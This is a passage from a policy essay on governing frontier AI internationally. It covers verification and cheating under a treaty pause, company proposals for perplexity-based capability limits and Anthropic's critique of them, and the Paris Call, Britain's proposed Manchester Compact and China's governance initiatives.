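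Most of these tools would also serve American export enforcement. A treaty would change who holds the information and whom the limits bind. If BIS alone ran the chip registry, it could use the records against Chinese companies while American companies trained without limits. A joint body would inspect companies from both countries, and neither government could lift a limit in exchange for a share of chip revenue. One design would require a majority of a chosen group of governments to approve some training runs before they could proceed.

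Putting several governments in charge would not protect users' privacy, and it would give more substance to Schneider-Joseph's fear of a worldwide authority over computing. It would not end containment either, because Al Ramiah and colleagues keep export controls and add limits on chip production. Countries that refused to join would probably be denied chips by all the members together. A pause could also keep today's leading developers ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic would keep the models they had already trained, while a newcomer in India could not legally train its first model of that size unless the treaty also guaranteed access.

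Cheating is the hardest problem, because a secret project gains the most when everyone else has stopped. The 20,000 H100s that could perform 10²⁶ operations in about half a year draw about 25 megawatts. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, then after 27 months 2,500 chips drawing about 3 megawatts could reach the same ability in the same time, and they would be much easier to hide. The panel could lower the limit, but more and more ordinary data centers would then need inspection.

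People evade export controls too, and a treaty would at least give inspectors permission to enter data centers. Governments could try this on a small scale before any pause by declaring a few large clusters to each other and letting inspectors check the declarations against electricity records. If China or the United States refused even that, a worldwide pause would have little chance.

### Limits the companies would agree on

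On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise only after developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate for the next level. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

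OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, and improving that probability to 1 in 2 lowers its perplexity to 2. Because perplexity measures the finished model, it accounts for better algorithms and data, which a compute threshold misses.

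Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model better at finding software flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model, much as it can use extra inference to stay below a compute threshold. Tests on dangerous tasks would work better, though evaluators would have to keep replacing them.

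Both companies at least want to measure the same thing, and a few rivals may agree on a common measure faster than governments would. But OpenAI's proposal would give control of the limits to the companies they restrain. Antitrust law may also forbid an agreement on pace, and a company that did not join could overtake the rest.

A company that slows down alone may gain very little time if the others keep going. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published on November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

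### Paris, Manchester and Beijing

Governments have so far asked for much less than a pause. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing warnings could still help. For example, a hospital in Lyon could prepare for an attack that a company in California has already seen.

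Britain hopes to reach more countries through its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which nations would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 usually works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken any of these until it requires nothing. A commitment to independent checks would be much stronger if it specified who does the checking and what happens when a model fails.

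In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported human control of AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Countries in the Compute Desert have good reason to welcome the promise of wider access. But neither proposal set a limit on training or offered foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centers, and an organization based in Shanghai could give Beijing some of the influence that critics object to Washington having. China's draft controls on 23 AI technologies are also hard to reconcile with its objection to other countries' barriers.

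The British and Chinese governments both say that humans must keep control of AI, so the G20 could probably agree on a statement saying so. An agreement to let foreign inspectors read the electricity meter at one large data center in each country would be much harder to reach, but both sides would learn more from it.
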